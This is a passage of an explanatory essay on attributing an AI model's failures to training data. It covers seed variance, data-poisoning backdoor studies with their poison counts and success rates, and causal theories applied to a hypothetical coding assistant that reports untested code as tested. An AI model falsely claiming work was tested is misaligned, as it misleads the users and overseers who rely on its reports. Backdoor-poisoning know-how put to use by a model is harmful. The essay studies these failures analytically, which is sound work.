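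Many comparisons use only one seed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, with one run for each of the 104 combinations. Some models were much more susceptible than others, with no clear relation to their size. The researchers acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates do not include the full variation between fine-tuning runs, so some of these differences may be due to the seed rather than the model.

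Some evidence also suggests that runs are more alike than they look. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for changing the learning rate during training. They looked for a run that had learned the advice at least as well as another but remained better aligned. The largest such gap in alignment shrank as they increased the evaluation sample, as we would expect if it were mostly noise. The experiment used only one model and one dataset, and it compared schedules rather than seeds. Still, it suggests that this kind of misalignment may be a near-certain result of some recipes.

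### Poisoned data

In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training data so that a trigger phrase later sets off an unwanted behaviour, called a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. They used three seeds for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of ordinary text and number of poisoned documents.

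The trigger was supposed to make the model write gibberish. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for all model sizes. With 100 documents, they saw no successful attacks. So the failure rate appears to go from near 0% to near 100% somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. Three seeds per combination could miss an occasional exception, but if the attack succeeded on all 24 models with 250 documents, an exception rate above about 12% would be unlikely.

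Fine-tuning can show a similar jump. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), an attack succeeded 1.7% of the time with ten poisoned examples and 100% of the time with 25. Each figure comes from a single run, so they don't show what happens in between. With 15 examples, every run might have a weak backdoor, or half the runs might have a strong one and the rest none.

Other backdoors vary much more between seeds. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows backdoors from pretraining through the later stages of training. In one test of 4-billion-weight models after fine-tuning on example answers, the attack's success rate averaged 16.2% over three seeds and ranged from 3.9% to 26.0%. If a model counted as having the failure only when the attack succeeded more than 5% of the time, whether it had the failure would depend on the seed.

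Poisoning is an easy case for token-level claims. Models trained the same way without poison had an attack success rate of 0.0% in every test. There was only one clean model of each size, but a model is very unlikely to connect a particular trigger with a particular attack by accident. The random choices affect how strong the backdoor becomes, but a model that has it almost certainly would not have had it without the poison. Token-level claims are harder to make about a tendency to report untested code as tested, because a model could pick that up from many sources.

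### How much of the variation is noise?

Some of the difference between runs exists only because test sets are finite. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, argues that this explains nearly all of the difference for standard image classifiers. He trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of labelled photographs, 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, changing only the seed. At the longest length, accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

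However, the luck did not carry over to other images. Jordan split the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, these runs were only 0.02 points better than average.

His explanation is that different errors by the same network are nearly independent. One test image, for example, was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks, and another by 60.7%. If the two results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of the networks would get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. Each answer is therefore like a separate toss of a biased coin, and the total number of errors will vary somewhat even among equally good networks. To estimate the real variation in quality, Jordan subtracts the part that coin tosses would produce:

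real variance ≈ Var(test error) − (1/n²) × Σ Var(error on image i)

In this formula, the sum runs over all n test images. The exact version also multiplies the result by n/(n − 1), which is almost 1. Coin tosses alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Subtracting the squares and taking the square root leaves a real standard deviation of about 0.03 points, so all these networks would be almost equally accurate on an unlimited supply of similar photographs.

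This argument applies to failures that consist of a high average error rate on inputs like the training data, not to errors on one particular input. The seed hardly changes the average error rate, so nearly all runs of a recipe will fail or nearly none will, unless the threshold for failure falls within the narrow range of rates across runs. But 63.8% of runs get the first image above wrong, and someone harmed by that error would have avoided it with one of the other runs, even though those runs make equally many mistakes elsewhere.

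Jordan also found two exceptions. One is unstable training. When he fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each, the real standard deviation was about 2.08 points for the larger model and 0.21 for the smaller. The other is a test set that differs from the training data. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 on sketches.

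Noise can't explain the variation that McCoy and colleagues found either. They observed a standard deviation of 17 points around an average accuracy of 19%. With that average, independent errors on a test of just 100 sentences would give a standard deviation of about 4 points, and a longer test would give less. Independent errors also wouldn't produce the two groups that Zhao and colleagues found, since the scores would cluster around a single average.

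Tests for misalignment usually ask about things the fine-tuning data didn't cover, so they are closer to Jordan's exceptions than to his main result. But researchers need to rule out noise before they attribute a difference to the seed. *PolyPythias*, for instance, found that measures of gender bias varied a lot between runs, and put this down to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias.

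### Large deployed models

There is less evidence for larger models. *PolyPythias* stops at 410 million weights because of the cost. It mentions another team that pretrained ten 7-billion-weight models with different seeds but did not release the intermediate checkpoints. Souly and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion weights. For the largest, they used three seeds for each number of poisoned documents and tested for one backdoor without first turning the models into assistants. The fine-tuning experiments on DeepSeek-V3.1 reach 671 billion weights, but both seeds started from the same pretrained model, so they provide no evidence about how pretraining might have gone differently.

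Larger models can vary either less or more between runs than smaller ones. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues with 10% exam questions, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model learned the answer format consistently, while runs of the smaller one split into two groups. But in the grammar experiment, three-layer networks all scored around 70%, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. A larger network may have enough capacity to learn either the right or the wrong rule thoroughly.

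For most deployed models, outsiders have one finished model and no published failure rate. If that model has a failure, the recipe's failure rate is probably not tiny, but it could still be as low as 5%. Other models can provide indirect evidence. If a company's successive models all show the same failure, an unlucky seed is an unlikely explanation. But if all of those models were also trained on the suspected source, we can't use them to estimate how often they would have failed without it.

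## What it means to say that a factor caused this model's failure

Even if the developers of the coding assistant knew every failure rate exactly, they would still need to know what it means to say that the forum threads caused their own model's failure. It isn't enough that they used the threads and the model fails, or even that the threads made the failure more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a natural first attempt at a definition, on which a factor caused an outcome if it was present beforehand and raised the outcome's probability in the circumstances that actually held. This definition would let us go straight from failure rates to claims about one model, but the encyclopedia shows that the condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation.

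### Two people throwing rocks

Suzy and Billy each want to break a bottle. When they throw, Suzy hits it 50% of the time and Billy 90%. Billy decides to throw only if Suzy doesn't, but there is a 10% chance he won't keep to this plan. Suzy throws, Billy doesn't, and her rock breaks the bottle.

If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy probably would have, and the bottle would have broken with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Given that she threw, the probability was only 54.5%, which is 0.9 × 0.5 for the case where she throws alone plus 0.1 × 0.95 for the case where they both throw. So Suzy's throw made the bottle less likely to break, yet it is plainly what broke it. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, because the cause forestalls a backup cause.

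Now suppose they throw at the same moment, and Suzy's rock hits while Billy's misses. Billy's throw raised the probability from 50% to 95%, but it did not break the bottle. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer calls an event like this a *fizzler*.

Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, gives an example with both problems. Two mafia bosses, Corleone and Barzini, each order a gunman to kill the same police chief. Corleone's man arrives first. He shoots 90% of the time and hits with half his shots. Barzini's man gets an opportunity only if Corleone's man doesn't shoot, in which case he shoots 90% of the time and hits with 90% of his shots. Corleone's man shoots and kills the chief. Given both orders, the probability of the death was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 53.1%. Without Corleone's order it would have been 81%, so his order lowered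 the probability of the death it caused. Without Barzini's order it would have been 45%, so his order raised the probability even though it played no part in the death. Requiring a bigger increase in probability can't repair the proposal, because the actual cause didn't increase the probability.

### The same problems in training

Pre-emption can happen before training starts. Suppose a company's software searches for forum threads to put in the training data. If it finds enough, it uses them and leaves out a set of machine-written dialogues. Otherwise, it uses only the dialogues. Either source can teach a model to report untested code as tested. This failure appears in 50% of runs with only the threads, 80% of runs with only the dialogues and 10% of runs with neither.

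In the actual run, the software found the threads and left out the dialogues, and the model failed. Without the threads, the software would have included the dialogues, so the threads lowered the chance of failure from 80% to 50%. But the dialogues can't have caused the failure, because they weren't in the data. If a checkpoint from halfway through training shows the model already copying how the forum posters claim that code works, it would be strange to deny that the threads caused the failure.

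A second company, which always uses both sources, gives an example of a fizzler. Its forum threads can teach a model to say a casual "works for me", and its dialogues can teach it to announce formally that all tests have passed. A model fails if and only if it learns at least one of these habits. Models learn the forum habit in 50% of runs and the dialogue habit in 80%, independently. With both sources, 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 90% of runs fail, and without the dialogues only 50% would. Tests halfway through training and at the end found the forum habit in the deployed model but no trace of the dialogue habit.

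The dialogues raised the chance of this failure by 40 percentage points, but they seem to have played no part in it. Runs failed 60% of the time with the threads and 15% without them, and that similar gap made it tempting to blame the threads. This was reasonable when nobody had looked at how the model learned the behaviour, but once someone has, the gap is only weak evidence of what caused the failure.

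### Lewis's chains of dependence

In 1986 the philosopher David Lewis proposed an account of causation under chance that deals with some of these cases. He first defines when an outcome *causally depends* on an earlier event:

- Both of them happened.
- At the time of the earlier event, the outcome had some probability x.
- If the earlier event had not happened, the outcome's probability at that time would have been at most y.
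- x is much greater than y.

For the third condition, Lewis considers the possible worlds most like ours in which the event doesn't happen. Direct causal dependence is enough for causation but isn't necessary, because causation requires only a chain of events from cause to effect, each causally dependent on the one before.

The chain explains why Suzy's throw is a cause. Just after Billy held back, her rock was in flight. It would almost certainly not have been there if she hadn't thrown it. If it had not been there, no rock would have been on its way to the bottle, because Billy had already missed his chance to throw.

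At the first company, the checkpoint corresponds to the rock in flight. Suppose half of the runs with threads have learned the posters' habit by the halfway point, and no run without them does. Without the dialogues, 90% of the models with the habit go on to fail, as do 10% of those without it. This gives the 50% failure rate (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5). The habit depends on the threads, and the failure depends on the habit, so the threads caused the failure.

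This fails in cases of *late pre-emption*, where the backup could still produce the outcome right up until the outcome occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a terminally ill patient who dies because someone mistakenly gave her too much morphine. Removing the morphine at any moment before her death would have left her to die of the disease. A training run would be similar if the dialogues arrived in its second half and would have taught the model to make false reports had the threads not already done so. Erasing the posters' habit at the halfway checkpoint would then leave the chance of failure high, so Lewis's chain would break there.

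The second company's dialogues are a worse problem for Lewis's theory. They raised the chance of failure from 50% to 90%. If that difference is large enough, the failure causally depends on them, and the theory counts them as a cause whatever happened later in the run, because dependence is enough for causation. According to the encyclopedia, Lewis acknowledged that his theory has trouble with events that raise a probability without being causes.

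### Halpern and Pearl's definition, with chances added

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, start from a set of variables and equations that describe how each variable depends on others. Their definition asks whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause when we hold certain other variables fixed. It applies to systems without chance and has three conditions:

1. The suspected cause and the outcome both occurred.
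2. We can divide the variables into those on the path from the cause to the outcome and those off it, and choose values for the ones off the path, so that two things are true. (a) Without the cause, the outcome would not have occurred. (b) With the cause, the outcome would have occurred, even if we also set any of the variables on the path to their actual values.
3. The suspected cause includes nothing superfluous.

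Part (a) reveals a dependence that a backup was hiding. Part (b) tests whether the process that began with the cause ran to completion.

Fenton-Glynn keeps the three conditions but states the second in terms of probabilities. Let W be the variables off the path and w the values we choose for them. The two parts become:

(a) P(outcome | do(cause, W = w)) > P(outcome | do(no cause, W = w))

(b) P(outcome | do(cause, W = w, Z = actual values)) > P(outcome | do(no cause, W = w))

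Part (b) must hold for every selection Z of variables on the path. As in type-level claims, "do" means that we set the variables from outside. If all the probabilities are 0 or 1, the "greater than" conditions are equivalent to the original "would" and "would not" conditions.

At the first company, the dialogues are off the path and the posters' habit is on it. We can therefore hold fixed the dialogues' actual absence. The threads then raise the chance of failure from 10% to 50%, which satisfies part (a). If we add that the model had learned the posters' habit, the chance is 90%, still above 10%, so part (b) holds too. The threads therefore caused the failure. They had seemed to make it less likely only because they kept the dialogues out, and holding the dialogues fixed removes that effect.

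At the second company, the dialogues satisfy part (a), because they would have raised the chance of failure from 0% to 80% if the threads had taught the model nothing. But the dialogues can affect the failure only by teaching the dialogue habit, which this model never learned. With that habit absent and the threads teaching nothing, the chance of failure is 0% with or without the dialogues, so they don't satisfy part (b). They would still make no difference if the variables off this path were set to other values.

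The threads satisfy both parts of the definition. If we hold the dialogue habit absent, they raise the chance of failure from 0% to 50%, and to 100% once we add that the model learned the forum habit. The definition also gives the right answer in the case of late pre-emption, because the model's failure depends on the threads again if we hold fixed that the dialogues taught it nothing.

### Caused by the threads rather than by what?

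The first company's developers may find it odd to blame the threads when dropping them would have made a failure more likely. Fenton-Glynn discusses a similar puzzle in which a doctor gives a patient two doses of a medicine. The chance of recovery is 10% with no dose, 90% with one and 50% with two, and the patient recovers. People are unsure whether the two doses caused the recovery. Giving two doses rather than none caused it, but the patient recovered despite getting two doses rather than one. On this view, a token-level claim is incomplete unless it specifies an alternative, as Hitchcock argued for type-level claims.

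The company's recipe could have included the threads, the dialogues or neither. Including the threads caused the failure compared with including neither source, but not compared with including the dialogues. A developer who wants to understand the model needs the first comparison. To judge whether the company would have done better without the threads, she needs the second, because the software would have used the dialogues instead.

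Whether the amount of data caused a failure also depends on the amount it is compared with. In the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues, the attacks worked with 250 or 500 poisoned documents but not with 100. If a model trained on 250 of them has the backdoor, the cause is that there were 250 rather than 100. Having 250 rather than 500 is not a cause, because the attack also worked with 500.

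### What the checkpoint adds

These answers depend on which variables we include. Suppose we describe the second company's run only by whether it had the threads, whether it had the dialogues and whether the model failed. If the run had the threads, the dialogues raise the chance of failure from 50% to 90%. We have left out the variables between the dialogues and the failure, so we can't tell that the dialogues taught the model nothing, and they count as a cause. The same problem arises with the throwers. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) explains that Halpern and Pearl had to add variables to the story to make it clear that Suzy and Billy play different roles.

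A checkpoint could also have changed the answer at the first company. Of every 100 runs with the threads, 45 learn the posters' habit and fail, and 5 fail without learning it. Suppose the deployed model had been one of those five. When the threads are in the data but the model hasn't learned the habit, the chance of failure is 10%, the same as with neither source, so the threads would not satisfy part (b). They would not have caused this failure, even though the failure rates would be the same as before.

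Fenton-Glynn's *Probabilistic Actual Causation* lists several requirements for an adequate set of variables. The values of each variable must cover all the possibilities without overlapping, and they should describe reasonably natural states of affairs. Variables must not be logically related to each other, and the probabilities must be the true ones. The hardest requirement to meet is *stability*, which means that adding further suitable variables must not turn a cause into a non-cause. There is no matching requirement for non-causes, because a factor counts as a cause if it passes the test for causation under even one suitable description.

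Stability is a very demanding requirement for training because many thousands of updates lie between the data and the final weights. Each update could supply another variable, so the claim that the threads caused the failure is provisional until someone examines those updates.

We could even include the random choices. On fully deterministic software, every probability would then be 0 or 1, and the answer could change again. If the first company's seed would have produced a failing model with neither source, the threads would no longer satisfy part (a) while the dialogues are held out. To apply the definition at this level of detail, the developers need to know what the same random choices would have produced without the threads, which they can't learn from the failure rates.

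### Does training have separate processes at all?

Suzy's and Billy's rocks are separate objects, so a witness can see which one hit the bottle. The effects of two training sources may not be separable in this way. One batch can contain both forum threads and dialogues, and the software combines the changes from all its examples into a single update to one shared set of weights. Later batches change the same weights again. A critic could say that the question of which source caused the failure has no single answer, just as there is none to which of two running taps filled a bath.

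This is a serious problem for part (b), which assumes that we can remove the dialogue habit and leave the forum habit alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this assumption *modularity*, meaning that it must be possible, at least in principle, to disrupt one dependence in a system without disturbing the others. If the two habits are two descriptions of the same weights, removing one might weaken the other, and it is then unclear which probability part (b) refers to. If they are one tendency under two names, they also break the rule against logically related variables.

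Suppose the critic is right and the contributions add up. Say the threads add 3 points to a model's tendency to make false reports, the dialogues add 3 and everything else adds 1, for a total of 7. If models fail above 5 points, removing either source would lower the total to 4 and prevent the failure, so both sources are causes by the simplest test. If models fail above 3 points, removing only one source wouldn't prevent the failure. This is *over-determination*, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) illustrates with two simultaneous fatal shots.

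An over-determined outcome still has causes. When lightning and an arsonist both start a fire, neither passes the simple test, but *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) explains that both are causes under Halpern and Pearl's definition. The threads and the dialogues would likewise both be causes. Halpern's later modification of the definition lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Removing the threads while the dialogues stay in the data then changes nothing, so only the two sources together count as a cause.

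Addition removes the difference between a source that took effect and one that didn't. Schaffer describes cases where this difference remains even though neither process is interrupted. A major and a sergeant both order a corporal to advance, and since the corporal obeys whoever has the higher rank, Schaffer argues that only the major's order caused the advance. In a sum, however, no contribution outranks another, and each counts according to its size.

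A data source in such a mixture is often neither necessary nor sufficient for the failure by itself. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, considers such factors a key challenge for theories of causation, and remarks that the exact meanings of "pre-emption" and "over-determination" tend to remain elusive. A graded notion may work better here, such as the *degree of responsibility*, a definition of which Halpern (2014) reviews in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* as a supplement to the all-or-nothing notion of a cause. Roughly, a factor is less responsible the more other things would have to change before the outcome depended on it. In the example, each source is fully responsible when the threshold is 5 but less responsible when it is 3, because the failure then depends on the threads only once the dialogues are gone.

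Still, the critic's argument doesn't apply to every case. At the first company, the threads displaced the dialogues when the software chose the data, so the two never competed during training.

Updates add up, but their effects can still depend on one another, because how much an example changes the weights depends on how badly the model currently predicts it. Once training on the threads has raised the probability a model gives to claims that untested code works, dialogues with similar claims will change it less. An early source can therefore produce part of the effect that a later one would have had. This is close to pre-emption, although it comes in degrees.

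Different sources can also leave different traces. If two attackers plant documents with different trigger phrases, testers can find out which backdoor the model has by trying each phrase. In Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment, most of the six-layer networks followed one rule or the other rather than a mixture, even though every update in a run changed the same weights. In such cases it makes sense to ask which backdoor or rule a particular model learned.

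Reporting untested code as tested is harder to trace to one source, because forum posts, dialogues and many other texts could all strengthen the same tendency. If testers can't find habits that point to one source, developers can usually defend only the claim that several sources contributed. There may be no fact about which one caused the failure.

### How the two levels relate

Lewis and the philosopher Daniel Hausman regard type-level claims as generalisations about token-level causes. On their view, "drowsy driving causes crashes" means that particular episodes of drowsy driving generally cause particular crashes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a generalisation can be true even if most instances don't fit it. For example, "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true although most mosquitoes don't carry it. Eells objects that drinking a quart of plutonium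 causes death even though nobody has ever drunk one, so there are no actual cases to generalise about. This objection is weaker for training, because a failure rate covers possible runs as well as actual ones.

If type-level claims generalise over particular cases, they also leave out detail. In a hypothetical recipe, the failure rate is 100% with the threads, the dialogues or both, and 0% with neither. When both are present, some models learn the habit first from the threads and others learn it first from the dialogues. The rates would be the same if every model trained on both learned it first from the threads. So even if we knew all the rates, we couldn't work out from them which source taught the habit to a particular model trained on both.

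A factor can cause failures in some models without changing the overall failure rate. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause it too, so in principle they could leave the overall risk unchanged. Hitchcock calls the overall change a *net effect* and the influence along one path a *component effect*. Forum threads might lead some models to claim success without testing, but lead others that would otherwise have made false claims to run the tests. If the two effects cancelled out, the type-level claim as defined here would be false, even though the threads would have caused the failure in some models.

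An older tradition, which includes David Hume and John Stuart Mill, holds that particular causal claims depend on general ones. On this view, Jill's smoking caused her cancer partly because smoking causes cancer. A standard counterexample is a golf ball that hits a tree and bounces into the hole. Hitting the tree caused the hole-in-one, but hitting trees doesn't generally cause holes-in-one. A defender can reply that the general claim should describe the case more fully, since a ball that hits that branch at that speed and angle does tend to go in. Similarly, threads that lower the failure rate overall might raise it in runs where the model is trained on them before any documentation.

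A fuller description, however, covers fewer runs. If it includes every random choice, it covers only the actual run, whose failure rate with the threads is 100% because the model failed. We would then need the same run's failure rate without the threads. But to know that rate, we would already have to know whether the model would have failed without them, so the general claim no longer helps us answer the token-level question.

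Eells holds that neither level is more fundamental. He analyses them separately, and his token-level account is based on how the probability of the outcome changed over time. The training cases support separate definitions, because the first company's threads caused a failure they had made less likely, while the second company's dialogues made a failure more likely without causing it. Failure rates still matter at the token level, because Fenton-Glynn's definition compares them at every step. The definition also requires facts about the individual run, such as which habit the model had learned by the checkpoint.

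There may be no definition that settles every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2010 Clark Glymour and eight colleagues challenged the whole project of analysing token-level causation. It adds that no existing analysis is widely believed to fit all our judgements about imaginary cases, and that these judgements may not be consistent with one another or track anything objective. Even pre-emption is disputed. Nearly everyone thinks a throw like Suzy's caused the bottle to break, but Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens deny that the pre-empting event is a cause in such cases.

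Someone can deny that the first company's threads caused its model's failure and still accept that runs fail 50% of the time with the threads, 80% with the dialogues instead, and 10% with neither, and that this model had learned the posters' habit by halfway through training. Developers who report these facts give others more information than they would by calling the threads the cause.

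## From failure rates to the single case

Developers often know less about an individual run than the token-level definitions require, but they may know two failure rates. In the running example, 60% of runs with the forum threads fail, as do 45% of runs without them. We can infer something about the deployed model from these rates, but less than people tend to assume.

### Sober's Connecting Principle

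Sober and Papineau, in *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, debate how type-level causes bear on token-level ones. Sober regards the two as distinct, but thinks that facts about the first can be evidence about the second. His Connecting Principle applies when a suspected cause and its effect have both occurred. The support for the claim that one caused the other then equals the strength of the type-level cause in the relevant population:

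strength = Σ [P(effect | cause, context i) − P(effect | no cause, context i)] × P(context i)

This is the average amount by which the cause raises the probability of the effect, weighting each background context by how common it is. For the threads, this average equals the effect defined earlier, 0.15 in the running example and 0.45 in the contrast case, where only 15% of runs without the threads fail. So the claim that the threads caused the failure has three times as much support in the contrast case, which fits most people's judgement.

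Sober wants us to define the population by everything we know about the individual. If we ask whether Harry's smoking caused his heart attack, and we know his age, weight and diet, we should look at people who share them. If we know only that he is an American adult, we have to look at American adults in general.

The principle can also be used to compare two possible causes. At the second company described earlier, removing the dialogues lowers the failure rate by 40 points and removing the threads lowers it by 10, so the principle favours the dialogues as the cause. That was the better guess before anyone tested the model, but the tests found no trace of the dialogue habit. This doesn't refute Sober, who claims only that the rates are evidence, which can be misleading.

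Sober's measure of strength causes a worse problem. He prefers the difference between two probabilities to their ratio, because a factor that raises a probability from 0.25 to 0.75 seems more powerful than one that raises it from 0.001 to 0.003. That is reasonable for judging which factor does more harm overall. But suppose poisoned documents plant a backdoor in 1% of runs, and no run without them produces it. The difference is 0.01, so the principle gives almost no support to the claim that the poison caused the backdoor in a model that has it, even though that model would certainly not have had the backdoor without the poison.

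Papineau objects to the way Sober sets up the comparison. On his view, Harry's smoking caused his heart attack if it raised the chance of one in Harry's actual circumstances. If his high cholesterol also raised it, both were causes, and we don't need to pick one. But we may not know whether either factor makes a difference in people like Harry. The overall rates are consistent with only smoking making a difference, only cholesterol, both, or neither, and Papineau doesn't see how to choose between these possibilities without further assumptions about the background causes.

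Sober is not confident that his principle is right, and suggests it may need more assumptions. Statisticians have worked out what the rates imply under various assumptions, starting with very weak ones.

### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, define the *probability of necessity* (PN) as the probability that an effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. For the deployed model:

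PN = P(sound if the threads had been left out | threads included, model failed)

The probability of necessity (PN) concerns whether this particular run would have failed without the threads. It can be high even though the threads aren't necessary for failure in general, since many other runs fail without them.

To calculate PN, we can give every possible run two outcomes, one with the threads and one without. Developers see only one of them. This assumes that each run has a definite partner in the other version of the recipe, such as the run with the same seed. However, different ways of matching the random choices can give different values of PN.

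There are then four kinds of run. Some fail either way, some are sound either way, some fail only with the threads, and some fail only without them. Let *a* be the share of runs that fail only with the threads. The two failure rates determine the totals in this table, and the totals determine every other entry once we have chosen *a*:

| | Fails without threads | Sound without threads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
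| Fails with threads | 0.60 − a | a | 0.60 |
| Sound with threads | a − 0.15 | 0.55 − a | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |

Because no share can be negative, *a* must be at least 0.15 (from the bottom-left entry) and at most 0.55 (from the entry to its right). The deployed model had the threads and failed, so it comes from the top row. PN is the fraction of that row in which the threads made the difference, *a*/0.60, so it must lie between 0.15/0.60 = 0.25 and 0.55/0.60 ≈ 0.92.

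In the contrast case, the same steps put *a* between 0.45 and 0.60, so PN lies between 0.75 and 1. The developers can then say that their model would probably have been sound without the threads. In the running example, they can't tell whether this is true.

With p₁ for the failure rate with the source and p₀ for the rate without it, the general formula is:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

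Tian and Pearl credit these bounds to the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland. The lower bound is the failure rate with the source minus the rate without it, divided by the rate with it. The upper bound falls below 1 when both failure rates are high. In the running example, 45% of runs fail without the threads but only 40% are sound with them, so at least 5% of runs fail with or without them.

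The same two rates alone cannot narrow the bounds further, because for any value between the bounds, some mixture of the four kinds of run has that value and produces the observed rates.

### When the source was chosen for a reason

The derivation assumes that whether a run had the threads is independent of how it would have turned out with or without them. Tian and Pearl call this *exogeneity*. It holds if the developers choose the data before drawing a seed.

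In a lawsuit invented by Tian and Pearl, Mr A chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, against 14 of every 1,000 not given it. These rates alone would give a lower bound of only 0.125 on the probability that Mr A would have survived without the drug. But among people who chose for themselves, half took the drug, and 2 per 1,000 users died, against 28 per 1,000 non-users. Combining these rates with the trial results raises the lower bound to 1.

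Non-users who died therefore made up 14 in every 1,000 people overall. According to the trial, the same number would die if nobody took the drug. So everyone who would have died without the drug was a non-user. The users who died would all have survived without it, so PN is 1 for Mr A. The trial could not show this because it assigned the drug at random, while in ordinary life terminally ill patients avoided it.

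Developers could create a similar problem by looking at an early checkpoint and adding the threads only if the model writes poor code. Models that write poor code early may be more or less likely to fail than others, even without the threads. Failure rates from randomly chosen runs would then be a poor guide to a model that got the threads because its early code was poor.

Outsiders may not know whether the threads were in the data. In that case, *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) multiplies PN by the probability that the exposure took place, given the outcome. If half of all comparable models had the threads, a failing model had them with a probability of 0.30/0.525, or 57%. The probability that the threads were present and made the difference is then between 0.14 and 0.52. The result also depends on how common the source is. In an example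 of Papineau's, 90% of smokers have heart attacks, but only one person in a million smokes and 10% of people have heart attacks. Learning that someone had a heart attack then raises the probability that they smoke to only nine in a million.

### If the threads never prevent the failure

The interval for the running example is wide because the threads might prevent the failure in some runs while causing it in others. If they never prevent it, the bottom-left cell of the table is zero, so *a* is exactly 0.15 and PN is exactly 0.25. In the contrast case, PN is exactly 0.75.

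Tian and Pearl call this assumption *monotonicity*, and epidemiologists often call it "no prevention". It always reduces the interval to its lower bound, so under monotonicity:

PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − p₀/p₁

People often use this formula without mentioning its assumption that the 45 runs that fail without the threads are all among the 60 that fail with them. Under that assumption, the threads make the difference in 15 of the 60 failures. But if the threads prevent 10 of those 45 failures, only 35 runs fail either way, so the threads make the difference in 25 of the 60 and PN is 0.42.

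The failure rates can refute monotonicity if the source lowers the rate, but they can't confirm it. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) explains that monotonicity concerns the same individual's outcomes with and without the source, and nobody ever sees both. Medical researchers can sometimes defend monotonicity on biological grounds, as with asbestos, which few people would expect to protect anyone's lungs.

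Monotonicity is hard to defend for training data. A forum contains posters who claim that untested code works and users who scold them for it, and a run could learn more from either group. Very small differences seem to be enough to change a run's result, so even a harmless source can affect it, and we have no reason to think that these differences only push it towards failure. Monotonicity is more plausible for a backdoor, which almost never appears without the poison.

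Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, call monotonicity restrictive and propose instead to limit how closely the two outcomes are related. One simple option, weaker than monotonicity, is to assume that the outcomes are not negatively related. For the threads, this means that runs that would fail without them are at least as likely as other runs to fail with them. At least 0.60 × 0.45 = 27% of runs then fail either way, so *a* is at most 0.33, and PN is between 0.25 and 0.55. In the contrast case, PN is between 0.75 and 0.85.

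This seems a fair assumption if some seeds make a model prone to exaggeration whatever its data. But it rules out the possibility that the threads mainly harm runs that would otherwise have been sound, while helping the others, and we can't tell from the rates whether that happens.

Chaoge and colleagues also deal with graded scores. Suppose the deployed model makes false reports in over 20% of tasks, as 30% of models with the threads do, and we want to know whether it would have stayed below the failure threshold of 5% without them. Since 45% of models without the threads exceed 5%, the rates alone allow any probability from 0 to 1. If 20% of models without the threads exceed 20%, monotonicity, the assumption that the threads never lower a model's score, reduces the upper bound to one third. The lower bound stays at 0 because the threads could have raised the model's score to 21% from 19%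 as well as from 4%.

### Causes that leave no excess

Greenland and Robins object to treating the excess of cases as the number of cases that an exposure caused. An exposure can prevent some cases, and it can also cause the disease in someone who would have developed it anyway.

The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for American judges, gives the example of an exposure that makes a disease start sooner. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on a lawyer's blog, disputes the example because epidemiologists can compare risks within particular periods after first exposure. Suppose a chemical gives people a disease at 60 that they would otherwise have got at 70. By 75, the disease is equally common in exposed and unexposed people, so a comparison at that age shows no excess. A comparison at 65 would reveal the effect, as Tortini suggests.

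The same pattern appears in the earlier case of late pre-emption, where the threads teach a model to make false claims before the dialogues can. Tests on checkpoints from many runs would show that the habit appears earlier with the threads. But the final failure rates might be equal with and without the threads. If so, PN for the final model would be 0 under monotonicity, since every failing model would also have failed without the threads.

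So PN does not measure the probability that the threads caused the failure in the sense of the previous section. With rates of 60% and 45%, the threads could have taught the habit to every failing model trained on them, even if three quarters of those models would have learned it elsewhere without the threads. PN would then be 0.25, although the threads would have caused all the failures. The two rates therefore cannot rule out that a source caused every failure in this sense.

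### When each run is itself a matter of chance

The calculation so far assumes that each run has a fixed outcome with the threads and a fixed outcome without them. In 1989, Robins and Greenland studied a different model, in which exposure only changes each person's chance of falling ill, so two people alike in every respect could have different outcomes.

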